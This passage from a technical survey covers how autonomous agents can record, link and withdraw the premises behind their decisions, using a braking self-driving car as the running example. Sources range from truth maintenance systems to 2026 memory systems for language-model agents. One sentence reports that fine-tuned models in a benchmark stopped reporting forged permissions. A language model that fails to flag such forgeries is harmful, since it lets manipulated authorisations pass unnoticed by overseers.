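where *P* is a proposition, *S* is a sign that shows how strongly the argument bears on it, and *G* is the grounds. The grounds include both the facts and the theories that connect those facts to *P*. For example, the facts that a patient is elderly and has lost weight, together with a theory of how symptoms relate to diseases, support the proposition that the patient has cancer.

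The sign can be "confirmed", "eliminated", "supported" or "opposed". An option is conceivable if no argument eliminates it. A conceivable option is possible if at least one argument supports it, and a possible option is plausible if no argument opposes it. Suppose a van is following close behind the braking car. Driving on would cause a collision, which eliminates that option. Emergency braking is supported because it stops the car well short of the object, but opposed because the van might run into the car. It is therefore possible but not plausible, whereas gentle braking is plausible.

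Fox and Krause also treat the decision itself as an object with attributes. A decision of the class "diagnosis" has lists of relevant theories and relevant types of argument, and a criterion for proposing options. If a record includes these attributes, a reader who wonders why steering round the object was never an option for the car can look up the criterion and find that it doesn't include steering.

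The scheme works without numerical probabilities, and Fox and Krause report some evidence that leaving them out hardly reduces accuracy. On the records of about 400 patients with one of five gastrointestinal conditions, simple rules were about as accurate as a probabilistic method (roughly 70%) and required half as much information about symptoms. But they also cite a simulation in which a purely symbolic system differed from a probabilistic one on uncommon diagnoses, those with a prior probability of 3% or less. A car's most serious mistakes are likely to involve uncommon events too, so its designers would be wise to record probabilities wherever they have good ones.

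### Expected outcomes and what could upset them

Recording the expected outcome lets people compare it with the result. If the car predicts that it will stop in 30 m but takes 36 m, one of its premises was wrong, even if it hit nothing. Langley and colleagues ask for the expected outcome of every option, because people can't judge a choice from the expected outcome of the chosen option alone.

With an expectation, the agent can also look for trouble before it acts. In *Anticipatory Thinking*, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer turn the psychological idea of the same name into three steps that a program can apply to a finished plan. Their example agent crosses a grid to activate beacons. It needs three actions to dig itself out if it lands in a sandpit. After any move, a wind from the east may also push it five squares west.

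The agent begins by finding the plan's vulnerabilities, which are conditions that many steps need and few events establish. For each condition the plan relies on, the agent counts the steps that need it and the times something establishes it before its first use. All eight moves in the plan require that the agent can move, and only the starting position establishes this, so the entry is ⟨can move, 8, 1⟩.

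Next the agent looks for events that could make the condition false, which Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer call conditioning events. When one step establishes a condition *p* and a later step needs it, the agent searches its knowledge for anything that could happen between the two steps and have the effect ¬*p*. In this example, the wind could blow the agent into a sandpit after any of its first four moves.

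Finally, the agent adds actions that reduce the damage. It can buy and pack a grappling hook before it sets out, which takes two actions, and then escape from a sandpit in one action instead of three. A record should include this expected saving, called an "anticipatory expectation", so that a reader can see why an agent heading for some beacons stopped to buy a hook.

Their measure of success multiplies the share of identified events that the agent has dealt with by the net benefit of doing so:

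(events mitigated / events identified) × (1 − cost of added actions / total impact of mitigated events).

In the example, the agent uses two actions to mitigate all four gusts, and each gust would have taken three, so the score is (4/4) × (1 − 2/12) ≈ 0.83. This is slightly too high, because the hook reduces an escape from three actions to one and so saves only two actions per gust. Using two instead of three gives a score of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

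The measure also omits how likely each gust is. If each has probability *q*, the hook saves an average of 8*q* actions and is worth its two actions only when *q* exceeds 0.25. More seriously, the first fraction counts only the events the agent identified. An agent that thought of one gust, dealt with it and overlooked the other three would still score 1/1 = 1 on that part. The example shows how the method works, but not how well, because Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer left experiments to future work.

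The braking car's weak point is its unchecked assumption that the road is dry, and ice is the conditioning event. An easy precaution is to measure how fast the car is slowing as soon as the brakes respond, while it can still do something else.

### Rejected options and when to reopen the decision

"Why did you do that?" often means "why didn't you do something else?" Winikoff and colleagues answer such questions by leaving out every reason that would have supported the alternative equally well. The object 40 m ahead is a reason for both gentle and emergency braking, so it can't explain why the car chose one over the other, but the van behind can. They also count preferences between plans, which they call valuings, as reasons. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that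 included valuings.

The reason for rejecting an option also indicates when the option might become the better one. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) represents a robot's justified action as

*a*\* = ⟨command, alternatives, rationale, counterfactual conditions⟩,

where the last entry lists what would have led the robot to choose differently. A person can then ask why the robot stopped and what would have made it continue.

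An agent can use the same conditions itself while it can still change its plan. In 1998, planning programs could take days to plan a large military operation, and the world changed in the meantime. Because a planner can't monitor everything, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, had the planner record the reasons for its choices and monitor only the facts in those reasons.

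Plan-based monitors watch the facts that the current plan relies on. If the plan includes landing a helicopter in Pittsburgh and fog closes in, the planner has to find another way. Alternative-based monitors watch the facts that led the planner to reject an alternative. If it preferred Washington but chose Pittsburgh because of bad weather in Washington, clearer skies there are a reason to reconsider. A change can lead the planner to add steps, remove steps it no longer needs or switch to an option it had rejected. In one military example, the goal is to make a river impassable by destroying every crossing that troops could use. When the planner learns of a new crossing, it adds a step to destroy that one too.

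Veloso and colleagues built the monitors into a planner called Prodigy and tested them on an artificial problem whose solution took up to 30 steps. Partway through planning, they made a fact true that allowed a shorter solution. The planner with monitors detected the change and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the change came after 20 planning steps than after 10. In a related test, a fact the plan needed became false. The planner with monitors switched to another option and produced a correct plan, whereas planning without monitors led to a faulty one. These preliminary experiments left open the question of whether a given change is worth acting on.

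That question is difficult because many failures are temporary. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that the vehicle won't reach for several hours. The jam makes the plan infeasible now, but it may well clear before the vehicle arrives. A reopening condition should therefore include a time as well as a fact, such as "the road is still blocked when we are 20 minutes away".

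Language models can write reopening conditions in plain words. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model write three to six "watch conditions" for a decision that has already been made. Each condition must describe a specific event that would make the chosen option unsuitable by the time of the action, and must name the districts, operators or services involved. The prompt doesn't cover events that would make a rejected option more attractive, so a designer who used it for a record of reasons would need to add a request for those.

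### The complete braking record

The record below fills in all nine fields for the car travelling at 12 m/s towards an object 40 m away, this time with a van behind the car.

| Field | Entry | Evidence or general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach the destination without hitting anything | Passenger's route; manufacturer's safety rules |
| Intended action | Brake at 3 m/s² until the car stops | |
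| Options considered | Brake at 3 m/s²; keep going at 12 m/s; brake at 8 m/s² | Rule that proposes options when an object blocks the lane |
| Premise: observation | The car's speed is 12 m/s | Wheel-speed reading |
| Premise: observation | An object stands 40 m ahead | Lidar return |
| Premise: observation | A van follows 15 m behind at 12 m/s | Rear radar return |
| Premise: rule | The brakes respond after 0.5 s | Manufacturer's brake tests |
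| Premise: rule | On a dry road the tyres can deliver up to 8 m/s² | Manufacturer's brake tests |
| Premise: default assumption | The road is dry | None |
| Premise: permission | The car may stop in its lane for an obstruction | Traffic rules for this road |
| Premise: prediction | The object will stay where it is | None (assumed) |
| Premise: prediction | The van's driver will react within 1.5 s and brake at 6 m/s² | Design value for human drivers |
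| Expected outcome | The car stops after 30 m, 10 m short of the object, and the van stops 9 m behind it | Braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*) |
| Rejected: keep going | Eliminated, because the car would hit the object after 3.3 s | 40/12 ≈ 3.3 |
| Rejected: brake at 8 m/s² | Opposed, because the van would hit the car | The van needs 30 m and has 24 m |
| Reopen if | The car is slowing at less than 2.5 m/s² half a second after the brakes respond | Wheel-speed readings |

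The van's distances are measured from the moment the car's brakes take hold and its brake lights come on. At 12 m/s, the van travels 12 × 1.5 = 18 m during its driver's 1.5 s reaction time and 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 m while braking at 6 m/s², for a total of 30 m. The room it has to stop is the 15 m gap plus the distance the car travels while braking. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it travels 9 m, and the van hits it at about 8.5 m/s. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 24 m, and the van stops safely.

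The car can't stop in time if it slows at less than about 2.1 m/s², but a threshold of 2.1 m/s² would leave no margin for acting on the warning. At 2.5 m/s², the car would still stop after 34.8 m. If ice limited braking to 2 m/s², the car would detect the problem from the measurement with about 28 m left, while still moving at 11 m/s. It could then consider steering round the object, which its usual rule doesn't include as an option.

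An alternative-based monitor would also track the van, because emergency braking becomes harmless if the van turns off the road. The record includes no condition about the van because gentle braking is already enough, and reopening the decision would take time without any benefit.

### How much to record

Writing the record delays the action. At 12 m/s, the car travels 1.2 m for every tenth of a second it spends on the record before braking, and it uses up the whole 10 m margin in 0.83 s. The car should therefore fill in a prepared form and refer to stored rules by name and version. It can store bulky evidence, such as the full lidar scan, after it acts, as long as the record identifies the scan beforehand. A language-model agent that is about to pay an invoice can usually spend several seconds on the record, although every extra field adds to the text that the agent has to generate and the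 company has to pay for.

The agent has to keep checking reopening conditions after the decision, which adds overhead. This overhead was insignificant in the Prodigy experiments, but Veloso and colleagues expected it to matter with a large set of monitors and were working on ways to rank them.

Evidence often contains information about other people. A camera image of the object ahead may show the faces of pedestrians, and an email assistant that quotes its evidence copies private messages into a file that auditors, engineers and perhaps a court will read. The designer can record the conclusion ("object, 40 m") with a reference to the image, restrict access to the image and delete it before the rest of the record. Once the image is deleted, nobody can check whether it showed an object, so the deletion date should allow enough time for a complaint or an investigation.

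A record can also be too large to read. The old digitalis program described both its medical steps and its own bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to its list of reasons for a reduction. Swartout thought the bookkeeping was more likely to confuse doctors than help them, and XPLAIN labelled those steps so that its explanations could leave them out. Dennis and Oren find in *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* that the root cause of a BDI agent's action is often difficult to understand, even though these agents store their beliefs and plans explicitly. In their method, two parties reveal their accounts of events to each other a little at a time until they find where the accounts differ.

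Language-model agents that work for hours produce far longer records. *Atlas* (2026) points out that a chronological log leaves readers to work out how the agent's choices relate to each other. It recommends a branching display that separates the directions an agent pursued, rejected and deferred, with links to the files that resulted from each. Langley would include only the detail a reader needs to understand the reasons for a decision. But Winikoff and Sidorenko found evidence that explanations with a single reason are too short. Storing every field and showing a reader only the relevant ones avoids giving too much detail or too little, but it requires more storage.

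*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* offers a useful test for deciding which premises to store. A premise is required if its failure would change what the agent should do. By this test, the car should record its distance to the object but needn't record its own colour. It needn't record the van either, because it would brake gently with or without the van. But if the object moved closer and the car hit it, people would ask why the car hadn't braked harder, and the van was the reason. The test therefore needs to cover the rejected options as well as the chosen one.

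## Linking premises to the decision so that support can be checked and withdrawn

A record can list every required premise without showing what happens when one fails. The braking car needs both the object and the dry road as premises, so it loses its reason to brake gently if either fails. But if both the lidar and a camera have detected the object, the car can lose one sensor and still have its reason. A reader can see this difference only if the record stores justification links, each connecting a set of premises to the conclusion they jointly support. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s developed ways for programs to store these links and update them when a premise fails. In 2026, several groups applied similar methods to the memories of language-model agents.

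### One current set of beliefs

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a subsystem that records the reasons for a program's beliefs and revises the beliefs when new information contradicts them. A separate problem solver draws the conclusions. In the braking car, the problem solver would be the planner, which works out that the car needs 30 m to stop. The truth maintenance system (TMS) would store the premises behind that conclusion.

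Each statement is a node. According to *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of course notes, a node stores the links that support it and the links it helps to support. A program can therefore work backwards from an action to its reasons, or forwards from a failed premise to everything that depends on it. It can also attach a rule to a node that runs when the node gains support, which is convenient for implementing a reopening condition.

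Every node is labeled IN if it currently has support and OUT if it doesn't. The usual kind of link has two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list, and is valid when every node on the in-list is IN and every node on the out-list is OUT. Three links are enough to represent a simple version of the braking decision.

| In-list | Out-list | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar return at 40 m | The lidar's window is fogged | An object stands 40 m ahead |
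| (empty) | The road is icy | The road is dry |
| An object stands 40 m ahead; the car's speed is 12 m/s; the brakes respond after 0.5 s; the road is dry | (empty) | Braking at 3 m/s² stops the car in time |

The out-list lets the program make assumptions. For example, the node "the road is dry" has an empty in-list but stays IN as long as "the road is icy" is OUT.

OUT means only that a statement has no current support. If the lidar fails, "an object stands 40 m ahead" goes OUT, but "the road ahead is clear" doesn't become IN, because it needs its own supporting link. If the program treated OUT as "false", the car could conclude that the road was clear and keep driving whenever its lidar failed.

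The TMS updates the labels when the planner adds a link. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a lecture slide, describes the steps:

1. The TMS stores the link with its conclusion and updates the nodes that the link mentions.
2. It checks whether other nodes depend on the conclusion. If none do, it labels the conclusion and stops. Otherwise, it collects the conclusion and everything that depends on it, notes their old labels and clears them.
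3. For each cleared node, it looks for a valid link whose support doesn't lead back to the node itself. The node becomes IN if the TMS finds one and OUT if it doesn't.
4. If a node that represents a contradiction has become IN, the TMS traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it.

Suppose another car sends a warning of ice, and the planner adds a link from the warning to "the road is icy", making that node IN. "The road is dry" then goes OUT because "the road is icy" is on its out-list. "Braking at 3 m/s² stops the car in time" also goes OUT because it depends on the road being dry. The planner doesn't have to search its other conclusions for ones that relied on a dry road.

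The third step also prevents circular support. Suppose the car's map contains an object because its tracking program predicts one, and the program predicts the object because it is on the map. A lidar return originally supported both entries. When the return disappears, the entries still support each other, and a program that checked only whether the links were valid would keep both indefinitely. The TMS clears both labels first. Neither entry can then become IN without the other, so both go OUT.

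### Finding the assumptions behind a contradiction

Suppose the planner considers moving into the left lane. It assumes, in this order, that the lidar is sound, that the left lane is free, that the camera is sound and that the road is dry. The lidar then reports a cyclist on the left, which contradicts the assumption that the lane is free.

A program that backtracks chronologically undoes its most recent choice first. It may try all four combinations of the camera and road assumptions before it reconsiders the left lane, although neither assumption has anything to do with the cyclist. With ten irrelevant choices, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, avoids this search with dependency-directed backtracking, which follows the recorded links from the contradiction back to the assumptions that contributed to it. Here, those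 are "the lidar is sound" and "the left lane is free". The program records that the two can't both be true and withdraws one.

The links don't determine which premise to withdraw. Doyle proposes that the problem solver use rules to choose between alternative systems of beliefs. A sensible rule for the car is to give up a default assumption before a reading from a working sensor, so it would stop assuming that the lane is free. The designer should store this rule in the record, since a car that made the opposite choice would steer towards the cyclist.

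Later theory did not remove the need for such rules. The AGM framework, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, sets out principles for revising beliefs rationally. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) notes that the framework requires a preference ordering over beliefs but gives limited guidance on where that ordering should come from. Exact revision is also computationally intractable in the worst case. The paper argues that the older programs, which had to run on the computers of their time, still contain useful lessons for building agents.

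In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, Doyle also says that recorded reasons are useful for explaining the actions of "responsible" programs.

### Every assumption set at once

Doyle's TMS maintains one set of current beliefs. To compare braking with changing lanes under several combinations of assumptions, it would have to switch assumptions and relabel its nodes each time. De Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) introduced a version that tracks these combinations at the same time. Each conclusion has a label that lists every minimal set of assumptions from which it follows, meaning that the conclusion would no longer follow if any assumption were removed from the set. The system also lists the assumption sets it has found to be inconsistent, called nogoods.

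To calculate a label, the system merges one assumption set from each premise's label, and repeats this for every possible combination. It then deletes any merged set that contains a nogood, and any that isn't minimal because it contains another merged set.

Suppose the car has a camera as well as a lidar, and its planner may propose a lane change. The decision rests on four assumptions:

- A: the lidar is sound.
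- B: the camera is sound.
- C: the road is dry.
- D: the left lane is free.

Both sensors have detected the object, and either detection is enough, so the label of "an object stands 40 m ahead" is {A}, {B}. Braking in time also requires a dry road (C), and adding C to each of these sets gives {A,C} and {B,C}. Changing lanes requires a free lane (D) instead, which gives {A,D} and {B,D}. The car's speed and the brakes' delay are known, so they add no assumptions. The set {A,B,C} would also support braking, but the system leaves it out because {A,C} is already enough.

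| Situation | Braking stops the car in time | Changing lanes avoids the object | Nogoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors detect the object | {A,C}, {B,C} | {A,D}, {B,D} | None |
| The lidar also reports a cyclist on the left | {A,C}, {B,C} | {B,D} | {A,D} |
| The car withdraws C | None | {B,D} | {A,D} |

The cyclist makes {A,D} inconsistent, because if the lidar is sound, the left lane isn't free. {B,D} remains, but adding A to it would create a contradiction. Changing lanes therefore has support only if the car disbelieves its lidar. The record should show {B,D} together with the nogood {A,D}, because a reader who saw {B,D} alone could easily miss this condition.

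The car then detects ice that limits braking to 1.5 m/s². Its stopping distance becomes

6 + 12²/(2 × 1.5) = 6 + 48 = 54 m,

which is 14 m more than it has. Both of braking's assumption sets contain C, so withdrawing C removes all support for stopping in time.

If the car only doubts that the road is dry, it can leave the labels as they are and ignore every set that contains C. If the wheel-speed readings later show good grip, the car can use those sets again without recalculating anything. If the car has measured the ice, {C} becomes a nogood and the system deletes every set that contains C.

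If an assumption appears in every set, the decision loses all its support when that assumption fails. The sets for braking, {A,C} and {B,C}, share only C, so the decision to brake still has support if one sensor fails, but not if the road is no longer dry. An engineer could have seen this in the record before the ice appeared.

The remaining set, {B,D}, does not justify changing lanes. It shows what would follow if the lidar were wrong, but wanting to avoid a collision is not evidence that the lidar is wrong. The car still has a reason to brake, even though it can't stop in time. Braking at 1.5 m/s² over the 34 m that remain after the delay reduces its speed to √(12² − 2 × 1.5 × 34) ≈ 6.5 m/s, and hitting an object at that speed is much better than hitting it at 12 m/s. This reason doesn't depend on a dry road. The record should therefore link premises to a specific outcome, such as "stops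 in time" or "reduces the speed of impact". If it linked them only to "brake", withdrawing C would appear to remove every reason for braking.

Keeping every assumption set can take a lot of memory and computation. If a conclusion rests on ten premises, each with two independent sources, its label contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets. DeCoste (1991) reports that standard labels tend to grow combinatorially as problems become more complex, and presents a variant that can compress a whole label into a single assumption. The compressed label takes less computation to build but can take more work to query. A car with a few prepared options can store full labels for those options, but not for every fact in its world model.

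### Reasons that conflict

An assumption set is either sufficient or not, but people often have to weigh reasons for and against the same action. Argument graphs represent these conflicts directly, with claims or arguments as nodes and links showing which ones support or attack others.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). The claim is what the argument tries to establish, such as that the car will stop in time. The grounds are the facts offered for it, such as the object's distance and the car's speed. The warrant is the general rule that makes the grounds relevant, here the formula for stopping distance, and the backing is the evidence for that rule, such as brake tests. The qualifier gives the strength of the claim ("presumably"), and the rebuttal gives the exception ("unless the road is icy"). The braking record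 already has fields for most of these parts, but it has none for the qualifier, even though "stops after 30 m" is an estimate.

The philosopher John Pollock named the two kinds of defeater. The ice warning is a rebutting defeater because it contradicts the premise that the road is dry. The fogged lidar window is an undercutting defeater because it makes the lidar's readings unreliable evidence about the object.

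A checker should respond differently to evidence against a conclusion and evidence that undermines its support. If the camera shows an empty road where the lidar detects an object, the car has two reports to reconcile. If the lidar's window is fogged, the car should look for other evidence of the object. Doyle's links can represent both cases by putting the fogged window on the out-list of the link from the lidar return and recording the conflict between the camera and lidar reports as a contradiction.

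Argument graphs also provide a general way to decide which arguments to accept when the attacking arguments are themselves attacked. A cautious rule from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. For example, the car may argue for changing lanes because the left lane is free. The lidar's report of a cyclist attacks that argument, and evidence that the lidar's window is fogged attacks the report. Nothing attacks the evidence of fog, so the rule accepts it, rejects the report and accepts the lane change again. The assumption sets give the same result, because a car that gives up A can still use {B,D}, but the graph also shows why the report was rejected.

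This result should worry the car's designer, because a sensor with a fogged window may still have detected a real cyclist, and the argument that the lane is free is only a default. The graph doesn't represent how much worse it is to hit a cyclist than to stop unnecessarily, so the designer has to add that as another argument or account for it when comparing outcomes.

When two arguments attack each other, as those based on the lidar and the camera might, the cautious rule accepts neither. Weighting the arguments can settle the conflict, for instance by favoring the sensor with fewer errors at that distance. But a weight that an engineer guessed looks as precise in a file as one derived from a thousand tests. Weights also make it easy to count the same evidence twice, for example when two reports of the cyclist both derive from the lidar.

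Someone also has to identify the attacks in the graph and decide which side prevails. Researchers have proposed many rules for accepting arguments, and these rules can give different results for the same graph. For a half-second decision such as braking, assumption sets are probably enough. An argument graph is more useful when people have time to dispute the decision. Safety engineers draw similar graphs to argue that a system is fit for certification.

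### Agents that act on outdated conclusions

Language-model agents often save their conclusions to avoid repeating work. An agent that publishes software might check that a library passes its security tests, save the result and skip the check next time. The result can become outdated without anyone contradicting it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a library called grouse uses a model called aspen, which relies on a signing key called onyx. The agent verifies all three in its first session with a user. In session 23, the user mentions that onyx has been revoked. In session 29, the user asks the agent to publish grouse. The agent retrieves its record that grouse passed, which was accurate when it was written, and publishes a library that no longer passes.

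Wang and colleagues designed a memory called Tether, which adds one field to each saved result to list the exact versions of the objects the result depends on. A language model fills in this field when it saves the result, because the conversation stating the dependencies is usually still in its context. Before the agent reads its memory, ordinary code follows the links through the entire store. If anything upstream has failed, the code changes the result's status from "passed" to "not established". Like a node that goes OUT, the library hasn't been shown to fail, so the agent has to check it again.

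The tests of Tether used 60 simulated worlds, where agents had to decide whether to publish 2,903 objects. The comparisons included the same memory without links, a version that withdrew every earlier result after any failure, and three published memory systems (Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti).

| Memory | Objects published despite an upstream failure | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 1.00 |
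| Same memory without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| All earlier results withdrawn after a failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether was nearly as safe as checking everything, with 37% fewer checks. Withdrawing all earlier results was equally safe but made the agent repeat checks on objects that the failure hadn't affected. Tether also repeats some checks unnecessarily, because it withdraws a result when a newer version of an upstream object appears, even if the old version still passes. It withdrew 9.6% of still-valid results, all because of this rule.

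Giving the agent more to read was less effective than having code withdraw the results. When the memory without links was shown in full to both the model that wrote it and the agent that read it, the agent still published 25% of the objects with an upstream failure. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues used Tether's links to show the agent the upstream records and left it to work out the consequences. The agent published 2.6% of the failing objects, compared with 0.3% when the code withdrew the results.

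### Following links that are already there

Tether's advantage over an agent that reads the links itself is consistent with results from *NAQD Env*, the benchmark that tests which planned actions a model withdraws. The benchmark gives models the premises, the actions that depend on them and any alternative routes of support, so they don't have to discover any dependencies. As events arrive, the models must choose a response for every action, such as proceeding, asking permission, withdrawing or resuming.

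Suppose action 1 needs premise *p*, action 2 can use either *p* or *q*, and action 3 needs neither. Losing *p* should then stop only action 1. A de Kleer-style label for action 2 would be {*p*}, {*q*}, so a program could immediately determine that {*q*} still supports the action.

The benchmark tested three models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 350 scenarios with three versions of the prompt. No model withdrew more than 6% of the actions that had just lost their support. In one group of scenarios, events invalidated 372 actions, of which Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 15 and Llama-3.1-8B withdrew none. Only one of the 3,150 runs matched the correct policy throughout. The models are old and small, and the limit of 384 tokens per reply may have caused some of the errors, so current large models could do much better.

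Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on thousands of examples raised the share of correct withdrawals from 3–5% to 63–86%. But another version, trained without examples in which alternative support survived, withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support. Neither fine-tuned model reported any of the forged permissions in its scenarios, although the original model had reported most of them.

A simulated gate that checked each proposed action against the true state of the scenario blocked every invalid one. The gate had information that a real controller might lack, so the result doesn't prove that it would work outside the simulation. It does show that ordinary code should follow known links, since it can do so exactly and with very little computation. In the tests of Tether, the pass over the links took 0.07 ms per request. A language model is more useful for finding premises and dependencies in text,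 which ordinary code can't do well.

### Keeping what the agent used to believe

A premise should stay on record after it is withdrawn. If a self-driving car has an accident, investigators need to know that it assumed the road was dry, even if it later withdrew that assumption. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each memory one of four states. An active memory can support current decisions. A memory that needs verification depends on something that has changed. A historical-only memory is kept mainly for questions about the past, and a superseded memory contains a value that newer information has replaced.

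The links determine how a change spreads. Suppose an agent recommends Hotel X because it has rooms on 10 January, and a booking decision uses that recommendation. When the hotel sells out, the memory of the available rooms becomes superseded, the recommendation needs verification, and the booking decision becomes historical-only. A memory about a similar hotel stays active because no link connects it to Hotel X. A program that invalidated memories by similarity might have withdrawn it.

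On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing method made 29. All of the difference came from the 100 questions that assumed an outdated fact, such as asking how to get to a hotel the user no longer plans to visit. PACMI has a separate check that warns the answering model about such assumptions. Removing this check raised errors on those questions from 3 to 50.

The links had a smaller measurable effect. When Wang and colleagues stopped changes from spreading along them, errors across all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model could read up to five entries at a time, so it usually saw the new information anyway. The researchers also supplied the correct links by hand, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent could find them. It provides clearer evidence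 against overwriting memories. A method that rewrote outdated entries answered 42% of the questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI.

### Finding the links later

Sometimes nobody has stored the links between premises and a decision, and a model has to infer them when the situation changes. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the shared plan. In their example, the agent has an itinerary, but the team has since replaced the hotel and the railway has changed the train's departure time.

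TRACE first removes memories that a recorded update explicitly replaces. A language model then looks for changes that might have undermined the remaining memories, and a second step judges each suspected pair of change and memory. TRACE can therefore reject a train recommendation because the destination has changed, even though no message mentions the train. The remaining memories must also be in date, relevant to the task, traceable to a source and within the agent's authority. If they don't cover what the agent still has to do, TRACE blocks the agent's return or resets its memory.

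In one benchmark, TRACE kept 92.6–98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the invalid information, depending on the language model. Restoring the whole memory would have kept the invalid information, and clearing it would have lost the valid information. When updates explicitly named what they replaced, TRACE had no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

TRACE was most useful for changes that undermined a memory indirectly. On a benchmark of such changes, its accuracy with a Qwen model was 52%, compared with 30% for the best of five alternatives. But in a separate comparison on part of the same benchmark, TRACE reached 59%, while a method that updated its memory as changes arrived reached 81% using about four times as many tokens. TRACE's accuracy also fell from 73% to 43% as absences grew longer, so an agent that will be away for a long time is better off recording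 what its plans depend on before it leaves.

### Missing and false links

A truth maintenance system can only follow the links it has. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) presents a ledger that tracks which evidence supports each claim in a computer-generated research paper. Like de Kleer's labels, the ledger stores every set of evidence that is enough to support a claim. The paper compares it with a Doyle-style and a de Kleer-style system on 3,600 simulated revisions. The two older designs matched a reference calculation every time, and the ledger matched it 3,551 times. So spreading a change along known links is largely a solved problem.

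The results were much worse when the links were wrong. Kumar and colleagues damaged the links in simulated papers, then counted the statements that should have lost their support but were still marked as accepted in the ledger.

| Damage to the links | Invalid statements the ledger still accepted |
|---|---|
| 5% missing | 17.2% |
| 10% missing | 24.2% |
| False links added, at a rate of 10% | 23.4% |
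| False links added, at a rate of 30% | 61.2% |
| Every group of jointly needed evidence split into separate links | 57.1% |

Splitting a group of premises into separate links makes each premise appear to be enough on its own, even though no link is missing. If the braking record linked the object and the dry road separately to "stops in time", the car could withdraw the dry road and still conclude that it would stop in time.

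False links can also keep an invalid conclusion in place, because the ledger treats an additional link as an alternative reason. In Tether, false links only caused unnecessary checks. Tether treats every linked premise as necessary, so an extra link can cause it to withdraw a result too soon but can't hide a failure. This is the safer default when a language model writes the links and mistakes are likely. The designer can add alternative sets of premises, such as {A,C} and {B,C}, after someone has confirmed that each set is sufficient.

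Missing links are dangerous in both designs. If each link has a probability *p* of being missing, a chain of *d* links has at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

For *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 3, this is about 27%. Wang and colleagues found that Tether's failure rate was roughly the value of this formula multiplied by the rate at which an agent without links publishes failing objects. That rate was 71% for objects three or more links from the failure, so about 19% of those exactly three links away would still be published.

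The language model found almost every dependency when the user stated it in the same session as the check. When the dependency came up two verification sessions later, the model recorded 66% of the links, and the agent published 22% of the objects that had an upstream failure. The agent published 1 of 370 such objects when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

An agent can also miss the failure itself. With a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Tether published 411 objects with an upstream failure. In 210 cases Tether lacked a link, and in the other 201 the model had not recorded the upstream failure. The model missed 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing. The designer therefore has to test whether the agent records failures as well as dependencies.

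Links that engineers write by hand can have gaps too. Suppose the car's lidar and camera share a power supply, E, that nobody included. Under the sets {A,C} and {B,C}, the car could safely lose either sensor, but one electrical fault would disable both. The correct sets are {A,C,E} and {B,C,E}. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger can't represent hidden dependence between pieces of evidence that appear independent, and neither can any other system until somebody records what the sources share.

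Where possible, a designer should take the links from a source that already contains them, such as a software package's dependency file. A language model can add the links that appear only in conversation, and the record can include the sentence each link came from so that a person can check it. Wang and colleagues advise an agent with incomplete links to verify everything if even one bad publication would be unacceptable.

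## Turning sensor and classifier outputs into premises

The evidence for the premise "an object stands 40 m ahead" has so far been a lidar return. But a lidar reports distances, each with the angle of the laser pulse, and software has to work out which distances belong to the same object. Camera images need even more interpretation, usually by a classifier, which here means a neural network that scores labels from a fixed list. An output such as "pedestrian 0.6, bicycle 0.3" doesn't include reasons, so a reader can't tell what the 0.6 depends on or what would undermine it.

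Gilpin's thesis presents one way to turn such outputs into premises. Her architecture, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), describes each subsystem's output in symbols, checks each description with a program called a reasonableness monitor, and passes the results to a synthesizer that resolves conflicts. Her main example is a simulation based on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### Describing the outputs in symbols

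The simulated car in Gilpin's slides *Identifying Multimodal Errors Through Explanations* (2020) has three subsystems: vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers the brakes, steering and power. The slides show what each subsystem contributes after a program translates its output.

| Subsystem | Original output | Description in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Labels for camera images | Vehicle; bike; unknown object |
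| Lidar | Distances and angles | Moving object, 5 ft tall, in the top left quadrant |
| Tactics | Log of mechanical readings | Moving quickly and straight ahead |

The vision labels are already words. A program finds edges in the pattern of lidar distances, estimates each object's size and tracks its movement. Another program summarises the mechanical log.

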